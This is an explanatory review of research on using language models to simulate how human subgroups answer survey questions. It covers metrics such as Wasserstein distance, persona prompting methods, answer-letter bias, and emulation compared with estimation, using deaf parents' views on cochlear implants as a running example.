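# Simulating Any Human Group with Language Models When Any Question May Be Asked

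## What it means to simulate any group on any question

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that computes the probability of each possible next word in a passage. Since the early 2020s, social scientists and AI researchers have used such models to simulate groups of people. They describe a group to the model, add a survey question, and treat the output as a forecast of how members of the group would answer. A group, or subpopulation, is any set of people defined by shared features, whether or not anyone has named it. Researchers want these forecasts for designing and piloting surveys and for building simulated societies. In the most demanding version of the task, a user may describe any group and ask any question, including ones the system's designers never considered.

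Suppose a user wants to know what deaf parents think of giving infants cochlear implants, which are devices that surgeons place in the inner ear to stimulate the hearing nerve. A polling organization would normally break down the answers to an existing survey by type of respondent. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses such breakdowns from a panel of about 10,000 Americans that the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. The breakdowns use twelve attributes, such as age, religion and income, but they don't include deafness or parenthood.

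Adding the missing attribute would not help much. *How many deaf people are there in the United States?* (2006) estimates that close to a million Americans are functionally deaf. Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students, gives the rate as 3.8 per 1,000, so a panel of 10,000 would include about 38 deaf people. More than half of Americans with hearing loss or deafness are 65 or older, so fewer than 20 of the 38 would be of an age to be raising small children, and not all of those would be parents. With 19 respondents, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

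The closest group in a pollster's data might be "parents of deaf children", but its results would be wrong for deaf parents. About 90 percent of parents of deaf children can hear, according to AudiologyOnline, a trade site for hearing specialists. If, to use invented figures, 80 percent of the hearing parents and only 30 percent of the deaf parents favored implants, the poll would show 75 percent of the whole group in favor.

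On most questions none of this matters. Deaf parents' views on highway speed limits are probably much like those of other people of their age and region. But the dispute over implants is about deafness itself. *My Child Can Have More Choices*, by Mitchiner and Sass-Lehrer, reports interviews with three deaf families who had chosen implants for their children. Mitchiner, who is deaf and grew up with deaf parents, recalls feeling betrayed and angry that doctors implanted deaf children. The paper describes the choice as still uncommon but growing among culturally Deaf parents (the capital letter marks membership of a signing community with its own culture), and says hostility has weakened since the early 1990s. It also cites a suggestion that people who regard deafness as a disability are more open to the technology. So even "deaf parents" may be too coarse a group, and the date of the forecast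 matters. Which features of people matter depends on the question, so fixing a list of groups in advance means guessing which questions will be asked.

### From next words to answers

Formally, a language model is a conditional probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far is the context, and changing it changes the probabilities. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but replacing "come" with "eat" reverses this. To generate text, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats.

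To get a survey answer from the model, the researcher writes out the question with its options lettered A to D, stops where the answer should begin, and reads the probability of each letter. Suppose the four letters get 0.24, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.16, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not answers. Dividing each figure by their total, 0.80, gives 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. These numbers are the model's prediction of the response distribution, or the share of a group that gives each possible answer. Researchers also generate many individual answers and tally them (emulation) or ask the model directly for the shares (estimation).

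To predict how a particular group would answer, the researcher puts a description of the group, or of one member, before the question. There is reason to expect this to work, because the training text comes from a vast number of people, and a program predicts how a passage continues more accurately if it uses clues about who wrote it. Argyle and colleagues accordingly assume that the model holds many distributions rather than one, and that the context selects among them. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the selected distribution belongs to the people described. For example, hearing people wrote a good deal of the text that contains the words "deaf parents".

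The type of model also matters. A base model has been trained only to continue text, as just described. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, often by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The result is called a post-trained model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that a base model's training objective encourages it to match the spread of what people in the training data wrote. Training on human preferences instead implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise. Giving the same sensible answer every time is useful in an assistant, but it doesn't represent the public's range of views. Drawing on their own and others' experiments, Sorensen and colleagues argue that standard post-training may make models worse at reproducing a population's spread of answers. Social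 scientists now treat the choice between base and post-trained models as a research decision. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared how well versions of six open models with and without post-training simulated human attitudes.

### Two ways to measure the error

Once there is a predicted distribution p and a real one q, the error is some distance between them. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

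TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. It takes no account of how far they would have to move. Wasserstein distance does. With options in order and one step apart, it is the smallest average number of steps per respondent that turns p into q, and one can compute it from running totals. Write Pⱼ and Qⱼ for the shares that choose option j or any option before it. For k options,

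W(p, q) = Σ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|, summed over j from 1 to k − 1.

This example uses an invented question with four options, "Would you favor a cochlear implant for a deaf infant of your own?", an invented group, and four simulators.

| | Strongly favor | Somewhat favor | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | |
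| Simulator A | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simulator B | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Simulator C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Simulator D | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Simulator A puts a fifth of the group at "somewhat oppose" when they belong at "strongly oppose". Simulator B puts the same fifth at "strongly favor". Each simulator has two options that are off by 0.20, so both have a total variation of 0.20, but their running totals differ. The real group's running totals are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. A's are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, which are off by 0.20 in one place. B's are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, which are off by 0.20 in all three places, for a sum of 0.60. B's sum is three times A's because B puts the fifth three options away from where they belong, and A puts them one option away.

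Simulator C shows why comparing averages is not enough. If we number the options 1 to 4, the real group and C both have a mean of exactly 3.0, even though C gives every deaf parent the same mild opinion. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions instead of the average responses that researchers have often compared.

Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance over total variation because survey options such as these have an order. They divide the distance by its largest possible value, k − 1, and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. On that scale A scores 0.93, B 0.80 and C 0.73. Simulator D, which spreads its answers evenly for every group and question, scores 0.83. A score in the 0.80s can therefore mean very little unless it is compared with the score from an even spread. When the options have no order, as in a question about which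 of four newspapers someone reads, Wasserstein distance depends on how the options happen to be numbered, so total variation is the better choice.

### Which kind of pluralism the task calls for

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people who disagree with each other. Sorensen and colleagues divided its aims into three, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) still organize their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, around that division.

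Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. A model has it if its response to a question covers every reasonable answer. On implants it would have to set out the case for operating early, the case for waiting until the child can choose, and the case for raising the child in sign language without an implant. A steerably pluralistic model takes a stated perspective, value or group as a condition and responds in a way that faithfully reflects it. Distributional pluralism is about frequency: the model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. Wu and Bodhwani write this last aim as

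P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the reference group, M the model and H the humans.

Simulating a group requires distributional pluralism, with the group specified by the user. The model must also be steerable, because it could not get different groups right if it ignored their descriptions. But steering alone is too weak a test. A model that always answered as a culturally Deaf parent who rejects implants would be following its instruction coherently, but it would be wrong about deaf parents, some of whom chose implants. Overton coverage is also too weak, because it counts a view held by 2 percent of the group the same as one held by 60 percent. It requires less evidence, though, so it is worth considering when nobody can find out how common each view is.

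The g in the formula is easy to drop, but dropping it hides errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question. In one group 80 percent say yes, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still correctly predicts 50 percent for the whole population. Its total variation distance is zero for the population but 0.60 for each group. Accuracy on national totals is therefore no evidence of accuracy on deaf parents or any other particular group. Models also sometimes respond strongly to a group label and produce larger differences between groups than real respondents show.

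In finer groups, each human figure is based on fewer respondents, so the target itself becomes uncertain. That may be part of why direct evidence is scarce. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that stated both an aim and a real human population to measure it against. Sorting these by aim and population gave 38 entries, because some works count more than once. Ten entries concern distributional pluralism for countries or regions, and only five concern it for subgroups. These counts depend on the review's search rules and are not a complete count of the field.

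### The first results, 2022 and 2023

Argyle and colleagues, political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, turned the idea that one model might stand in for many groups into a research program. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They proposed that it had many biases, each belonging to some part of the public, and that a suitable context could bring out the right one. Critics at the time mostly discussed the "bias" of such models as one overall slant. Argyle and colleagues named the property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model mirror those within human subpopulations. They set four criteria as evidence of it, without numerical thresholds: people should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones; readers should be able to infer the described person's background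 from the response; the response should follow naturally from the context; and the correlations among attitudes, demographics and behavior should match those in human data.

Their method, silicon sampling, corrects the proportions in which GPT-3 mixes groups of people. Those proportions are wrong by default because the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. The share voting a certain way is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), where B is a person's background. Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from real survey participants and used GPT-3 only for P(V | B). For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white") and had GPT-3 continue it.

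In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as human participants had done in an earlier survey. One simulated strong Republican described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

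In the second study, GPT-3 predicted votes for president from backstories based on up to ten facts from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Its predicted share for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1 percent, compared with 40.4 percent among the human respondents. For Donald Trump, it predicted 43.2 percent in 2016, compared with 47.7 percent among respondents, and 47.2 percent in 2020, compared with 41.2 percent. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. The correlation between individuals' simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. In the third study, GPT-3 received a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by 0.026 on average.

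These were striking results for a program not built for the purpose, but the vote study was an easy test because the ten facts included party identification and ideology, which largely determine how a person votes in the United States. The match broke down among pure independents, whose party identification doesn't help predict their vote, and it was especially poor in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. That is true, but it also suggests that much of the success elsewhere came from the party and ideology information in the backstory. High correlations can also occur alongside errors in level. Of the three elections, 2020 had the best correlation and the largest error in the total, six points.

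Santurkar and colleagues covered more topics and used a stricter measure. They assembled 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, on subjects from abortion to automation, along with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They recorded the answer probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and scored each model against each group with the Wasserstein measure described above. At first they described no group to the models, to see whose opinions the models expressed by default.

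No model's opinions closely matched those of the US public as a whole. The typical gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and the widowed. Post-training shifted the models' opinions. Base models were closer to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and well-off people. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, had lost nearly all variation in opinion and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, the same kind of error as Simulator C's, which gives a whole group one opinion.

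Santurkar and colleagues then described 22 of the groups to the models and asked 500 questions on which groups tend to disagree. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to those of the group described, and the groups that had been poorly represented before remained so.

The two papers measured different things, so both sets of results can hold, though readers have often taken one to show that models can represent groups and the other that they cannot. Argyle and colleagues gave a base model up to ten facts about each person, asked about partisan politics, and looked mainly at correlations. Santurkar and colleagues gave one fact or none, asked about nearly everything, and measured how far apart whole distributions were. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Models forecast well when the description contains the facts that decide people's answers on the topic.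 Nobody has shown which facts those are when deaf parents are asked about implants.

### Two open sets

We can picture any test of a simulator as a grid with a row for each group and a column for each question. Santurkar and colleagues' grid has 60 rows and 1,498 columns, or nearly 90,000 cells. The request about deaf parents falls outside this grid. A request can fall outside the grid in two ways, which need different remedies.

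The table may have no row for the group. For example, a pollster may have asked about cochlear implants without recording who was deaf. Real answers from the group would settle the matter, but it is hard to find enough of its members, and the same work would be needed for every other group. Features combine into far more groups than any table could hold. The model may also have had little to learn from if few members of the group have written about themselves. Mitchiner and Sass-Lehrer note that few researchers have studied deaf families' experiences.

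Data may also be missing for the question rather than the group. Pollsters survey Americans over 65 constantly, but if the question is about a device that went on sale last week, there are no answers to compare with the simulated ones. All the evidence then comes from other questions, and someone has to judge how well it applies to the new question. Argyle and colleagues wrote that before trusting a silicon sample, one must check the model's fidelity for both the subject under study and the groups of interest. That check is impossible to complete in advance when any question may be asked. Sorensen and colleagues add that for many open-ended queries it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exist.

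A designer also cannot settle the list of groups before considering the questions, because a new question can require a new group. For example, a pollster asking about operations on infants had little reason to separate deaf parents from hearing ones until surgeons began giving deaf children cochlear implants.

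## Telling the model which group to speak for

A persona prompt is text that tells the model which person or group to answer as. When there is no fixed list of groups to pick from, the prompt is the only place where a user can ask for deaf parents rather than parents in general. Researchers have used four kinds: a short label, the full profile of one survey respondent, a profile drawn at random from known population shares, and a generated life story. Each requires different prior knowledge of the group, which largely determines whether a user can apply it to beekeepers, people with lupus or believers in astrology. Theory gives little help in choosing among them. *Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants* points out that no general method exists for deciding how to present personal information in a prompt, or for ensuring that the model uses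 it properly.

### Labels

A label names one or two features of the group, as in "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", and comes before the survey question. The user needs to know only what the group is called, so a label produces an answer for any group the user can describe.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether that answer is closer to the group's real one. It used 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and work emails that 971 people had rated on five-point scales for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. The data include each rater's gender, age, race and education. The model has to match how a group's ratings spread over the five options, which is very similar to predicting a group's survey answers, though rating a comment is not the same as giving an opinion in a survey.

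They ran 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, 11 of which came in both base and post-trained versions. For each text and group, they scored each model's prediction with and without the label, using the Wasserstein score, on which 1 is a perfect match. The effect of the label is the score with it minus the score without it. A negative effect means the label moved the model away from the group it named.

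Without a label, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a label moved the base models closer to every group on average. For post-trained models, the average effect was about zero, with gains for White raters and men and losses for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black raters, meaning that models told to answer as a Black person gave ratings less like those of Black people than models given no description. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women, or about a third of a step on the scale per rater. The gains and losses did not divide perfectly between majority and minority groups, since raters with only a high-school education gained and those with graduate degrees lost.

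Comparing the size of each shift with the real difference between groups helps explain the losses. These are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, for post-trained models:

| Task | Group | Real difference from all raters | Shift after adding the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
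| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but telling the model to speak for them overshot that difference by about half. Telling it to speak for women also raised its offensiveness ratings, although women rated the comments like everyone else. For politeness, telling it to speak for Asian raters moved its ratings in the opposite direction from the real difference.

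A label can also improve the score for the wrong reason. The models rated the emails much less polite than people did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.58), so almost any increase in the ratings improved the score. But only 5 of 11 labels moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

Larger models were more accurate, but they gained no more from labels than small ones. Without labels, post-trained models were 0.077 ahead of base models, so a base model with a label still did worse, on average, than a post-trained model without one. When Occhipinti and colleagues reworded the label as an interview in which the rater states their own background, post-trained models' answers moved away from the ratings of all sixteen groups, including White raters. Whether labels helped with majority groups thus depended on the wording, but they made answers less accurate for Black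 raters under both wordings. The study covers three tasks in English and no proprietary models. Each text had about six ratings, so a group's "distribution" for one text was often a single person's rating.

Group labels can also lead a model to understate large differences between groups, even if they lead it to exaggerate small ones on other topics. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared pairs of groups, each defined by up to four features, whose real answers differed strongly. The models often produced very similar answers for both groups.

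The most direct test for groups defined by an interest or a belief used Reddit's topic forums. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had two Gemini models write comments on 2020 news stories about Covid-19 as members of 207 of these communities. Naming the community helped the models reproduce its general attitude, so communities that were more negative than others in reality also tended to be more negative in the simulation. It hardly improved the models' reactions to particular stories. The share of simulated comments with the right attitude rose from 59 to 63 percent for the newer model and fell from 63 to 62 percent for the older one, and improvements in some communities came with declines in others. This second result matters more here because an unforeseen question is more like a particular news story than like a community's usual mood.

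Labels for illnesses and disabilities can also lead a model to understate people's difficulties. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three older models write social media posts as people with deafness, autism, depression and other conditions. The generated posts were more cheerful than posts by disabled Reddit users and often left out the difficulties that real people described.

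### Profiles of real respondents

Argyle and colleagues built their silicon samples from short profiles of real survey respondents. Later profiles are longer. For example, *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) uses a template, filled in from the World Values Survey, that covers the respondent's occupation, home language, town size and number of children, as well as the education of their spouse and parents.

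Because every profile describes a real person, features occur together as often as they do in life. But the method works only if someone has already surveyed the group's members and recorded the feature that defines them. If no survey asked about beekeeping, a researcher can only add "You keep bees" to the profiles of ordinary respondents. The simulated beekeepers will then match the general public in age, politics and region, though real beekeepers may not.

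Detailed profiles also tend to produce simulated people whose opinions are too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human answers across three model families and three surveys. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as human ones, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Real party supporters disagree with their party on some issues far more often than simulated ones do.

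### Profiles drawn from known shares

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, removed the need for individual records. They took eight features from the 2020 American National Election Studies, including race, age, party and church attendance, and kept only the share of respondents in each category. To create a simulated person, they drew a value for each feature from those shares, wrote the result as a first-person description, and had GPT-3.5 answer a question. Repeating this 5,441 times, once for each person in the survey, cost 70 cents.

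Drawing the features separately loses the connections between them. If 40 percent of a hypothetical group are Republicans and 30 percent are liberals, the procedure makes 12 percent of the simulated people liberal Republicans, however rare they really are.

The forecast of the 2020 vote was still very accurate. Over ten runs, an average of 57.4 percent of the simulated people chose Biden, compared with about 59 percent of the human respondents. The random profiles did better than profiles of the real respondents, which gave 55.6 percent. But the forecast was wrong within each party, because 99.96 percent of simulated Democrats and 99.22 percent of simulated Republicans voted for their own party's candidate, a higher share than among the real partisans. Small samples were also unreliable. Trump came out ahead with 108 simulated people, and Sun and colleagues suggest starting with at least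 200.

The simulated distribution matched the human one on only one of ten other political questions, the one about income inequality. On same-sex marriage, the simulation reversed the order of two groups. Among human respondents, 70 percent of White people and 57 percent of Black people approved, while in the simulation 77 percent and 96 percent did. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training had taught GPT-3.5 to give inoffensive answers, and that this tendency was stronger for some groups. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Occhipinti and colleagues found related distortions in much newer models.

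To use this method for a new group, a researcher needs to know what share of the group has each feature. A patient registry might publish the age and sex of people with lupus, and a beekeepers' association might survey its members. Such figures often don't exist for people who share a belief. The researcher must also add the group's defining feature as a label, because a realistic mix of ages and incomes doesn't indicate that these people keep bees.

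### Generated life stories

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, replaced lists of features with first-person life stories. In one of them, a person in their sixties recalls a childhood in the backwoods, going to school hungry, and a mother who spent the food money on roses. Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. A model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times. This produced about 10,000 stories.
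2. The model reads each story and answers demographic questions as its narrator. Repeating the questions gives probabilities, since a story may never state the narrator's age or education.
3. The researchers match stories to the people in a real survey. The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the person's features. If a narrator has a 0.8 chance of being over 65 and a 0.6 chance of having no degree, the weight for a person with both features is 0.48.
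4. The model receives the matched story, together with the real person's demographic features, and answers the survey.

Moon and colleagues tested this on three Pew surveys, mainly with base models because they found the opinions of post-trained models too skewed. With Llama 3 70B, matching each respondent to the best available story brought the simulated answers 3 to 10 percent closer to the human ones than the better of two short descriptions did. The "up to 18%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the advantage of careful matching over random matching. With Mixtral 8x22B, a short biography did better than the stories on two of the three surveys. The errors remained large. Even on the survey Llama simulated most accurately, its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.227, compared with 0.057 between two random halves of the human sample.

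*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the method, a web platform with 35,000 stored stories. In the paper's tests with a small Llama model, stories reduced the distance by 23 to 37 percent compared with the better short description. Users can also add a feature of their own. For example, a user could write the question "Do you keep bees?", and the model would estimate the probability that each narrator would give a particular answer. The platform can then rank the stories by that probability and select as many as the user requests.

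This makes life stories usable for groups defined by a hobby, an illness or a belief. But if a story never mentions bees, the probability that its narrator keeps them is a guess from the rest of the narrator's life, so a stereotype of beekeepers can influence which stories the platform selects. Rare groups may also have too few stories. If the collection mirrored the American population, about 133 of the 35,000 narrators would be deaf, and far fewer would be deaf parents of young children, yet a user who asked for 200 deaf parents would still get 200 stories. Neither of the platform's two case studies compares a user-defined group with real members.

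Detailed personas can lose their advantage when they are poorly selected. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from public records of people's behavior. Personas from sources unrelated to the survey rarely did better than basic demographics, largely because they came from the wrong population. Accuracy improved substantially when the personas were correctly assigned to the target groups.

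| Description | What the user must know in advance | Can it specify beekeepers, lupus patients or believers in astrology? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What the group is called | Yes, but the answers may follow a stereotype |
| Real profiles | Individual records of members | Only if a survey recorded the feature |
| Random profiles | The share of each feature within the group | Only if someone has published the shares, and with a label added |
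| Life stories | The target group's demographics, or a question that identifies members | Yes, with an added question, but nobody has shown that it is accurate |

### When a longer description helps

Profiles and life stories rest on the assumption that knowing more about people makes their answers easier to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into four parts:

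answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. The person signal is how far someone's answers lie above or below average across all questions. The person-by-item signal is what is particular to that person on that question, and noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

In this invented example, four parents each rate three proposals from 0 (oppose) to 100 (support). The ratings don't include noise yet.

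| | Implants for deaf infants | Sign language classes in schools | Higher speed limits | Person signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (deaf) | 25 | 85 | 55 | +5 |
| Ben (deaf) | 25 | 85 | 25 | −5 |
| Carla (hearing) | 75 | 35 | 55 | +5 |
| Dev (hearing) | 75 | 35 | 25 | −5 |
| Item mean | 50 | 60 | 40 | |

Ana's ratings differ from the item means by −25, +25 and +15. The average of these is +5, her person signal. Subtracting it leaves her person-by-item signals:

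| | Implants | Sign language | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −30 | +20 | +10 |
| Ben | −20 | +30 | −10 |
| Carla | +20 | −30 | +10 |
| Dev | +30 | −20 | −10 |

If Ana answers 30 on implants one day, her answer splits into 50 + 5 − 30 + 5, where the last 5 is noise. The variance of each signal is the average of its squared values, which is 25 for the person signal and about 467 for the person-by-item signal.

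Now suppose a program always predicts the item mean, whoever is answering. It misses by 25 points on the first two proposals and by 15 on the third, or about 22 on average, so it would score 78 on a scale where 100 means no error. Ahn and colleagues found that this simple method beat the language models in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. One of the datasets contains GPT-3 predictions from Argyle and colleagues' study. The comparison favors the simple method because that method uses real answers to the question, which nobody has for a new question. But the result shows that a high accuracy score does not mean the model has learned anything about the person.

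To separate noise from stable opinion, Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same 49 questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After removing the item means, they found that noise made up 38.8 percent of the variance, the person signal 6.4 percent and the person-by-item signal 54.8 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, working from detailed records of each person, recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal.

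Adding detail to the persona helped only slightly. Ahn and colleagues found that, in a second dataset, GPT-4.1 predicted 0.1 percent of the variation in people's differences from the item mean with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographics, and 4.4 percent with a full record that included personality measures and economic preferences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both no longer current, did no better with the full record.

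The exception was a set of ten questions about support for government policies. On these, the person-by-item signal the model recovered made up 13.4 percent of the variance, compared with 0.4 percent on 29 questions about other subjects, although people's stable differences were about as large in both sets. This is probably because the records contained political information and the training text contains a lot about how politics relates to policy. Ahn and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their comparison whether the records lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

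A further test suggests that the records contained at least some of the information needed to predict people's answers. Ahn and colleagues fitted ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records. It predicted 15.4 percent of the variation in the first dataset, about three times the language model's share, and 9.0 percent in the second, about twice the language model's share. The regression had a large advantage, though, because it could learn which features mattered for each question from other people's answers to that question, while the language model had to rely on what it had already learned.

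The same split applies to groups. A group's average difference from the public on a question is the average of its members' person signals plus the average of their person-by-item signals, and in a large group the noise mostly cancels out. In the example, Ana's and Ben's person signals cancel. Their person-by-item signals on implants average −25, which is the whole difference between the deaf parents and the average parent. On speed limits their signals cancel, so the deaf parents are exactly average. Private tastes also cancel, so a model that predicts individuals poorly may still predict groups well.

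Predicting the −25 requires knowing that deafness lowers support for implants in this example, and by how much. Ana's age, income and personality help only if they also affect opinions on implants and the model captures those effects. A fifty-line profile that omits her deafness could be less useful than the word "deaf".

Randomly added variety doesn't supply this knowledge either. To make simulated partisans less uniform, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* gives each one a level of political engagement, priorities among six basic values, and departures from the party line on particular issues. These traits are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, not from anyone's survey answers. They can make a simulated public disagree more realistically, but they contain no information about which way deaf parents differ from other parents.

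The features that matter change with the question, so either the user or an automated system has to choose them again each time.

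## Getting a distribution of answers from the model

After describing a group in the prompt, a researcher has to turn the model's output into a response distribution. The researcher can read the probabilities of the answer letters (first-token probabilities), generate many answers and count them (emulation), or ask the model directly what share of the group would choose each answer (estimation). These methods can give very different results for the same model and group.

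Emulation adds little if the model may answer only with a letter. A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.3 will generate "A" in about 30 percent of runs, so counting the answers reproduces the first-token probabilities with some sampling error. The results can differ when the model answers in free text, which a person or another program sorts into the survey's options. Estimation needs only the model's text, so it also works with commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

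### Letters and order

First-token probabilities take little compute, since one run gives the whole distribution, and many early studies relied on them. But they partly reflect how the options are laid out. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The prompts described no group, and the output was compared with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, and nearly all say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given base model spread its probabilities about equally widely on both questions.

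To find out why, the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders, leaving the letters in place. In an invented yes-or-no example, a model gives option A a probability of 0.70 when A is "yes" and 0.60 when A is "no", which leaves 0.40 for "yes" in the second order. Averaged over the two orders, "yes" gets 0.55 and the letter A gets 0.65. A model unaffected by the letters would give A an average of 0.50, so this model has an "A-bias" of 0.15. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, so correcting for the bias this way takes 24 runs instead of one.

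All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A. After averaging over the orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to an even spread on every question, so most of the apparent differences between models came from the choices' letters and positions. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched the census best, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

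This casts doubt on part of what Santurkar and colleagues found. A simulator that spreads its answers evenly will best match whichever group is most evenly divided, regardless of who wrote its training text. On the Pew questions, people with low incomes and moderate politics are among the most evenly divided groups, while people over 65 and the widowed are among the least. Santurkar and colleagues reported that models represented the first set of groups well and the second poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in two international collections of opinion questions.

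Their models are old, and census questions ask for facts rather than opinions. But newer models still have the problem. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested base models from the Qwen3 family. First-token accuracy was best at 8 billion parameters and fell nearly to the level of an even spread at 14 billion, possibly because the larger model favored certain positions more strongly.

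### Emulation compared with estimation

Grief-Albert and colleagues suspected that researchers disagreed about simulation partly because some had tested emulation and others estimation. They tested both on 59 four-option questions about economic issues that Pew asked in September 2019. Each question came in seven versions, one with no group described and one each for Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with upper incomes, and Protestants. They used three pairs of models, each with a base and a post-trained version.

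For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in free text, without seeing the options. The base models continued the transcript of an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were told to answer as a person with that attribute. Another model then sorted the answers into the four options. It agreed with a human annotator on 74 percent of 200 sampled answers, and 79 to 87 percent of the base models' answers were usable. For estimation, the models saw the options and stated a percentage for each.

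The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, in steps along the answer scale. An even spread across the four options has a distance of 0.582.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |
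| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 0.267 |

The base models were better at emulation than the post-trained models in all 21 comparisons (three pairs and seven versions), on both Wasserstein and total variation distance. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than an even spread. Their answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by shared two-word phrases. The researchers had already raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety by evening out the token probabilities.

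The base models were better only in relative terms. On total variation, they beat an even spread in just 11 of the 21 comparisons. They tended to put people near the correct end of the scale but get the share for each option wrong. Some of that error comes from the small number of runs, since even a perfect simulator would miss by about 0.07 with about 80 usable answers per question.
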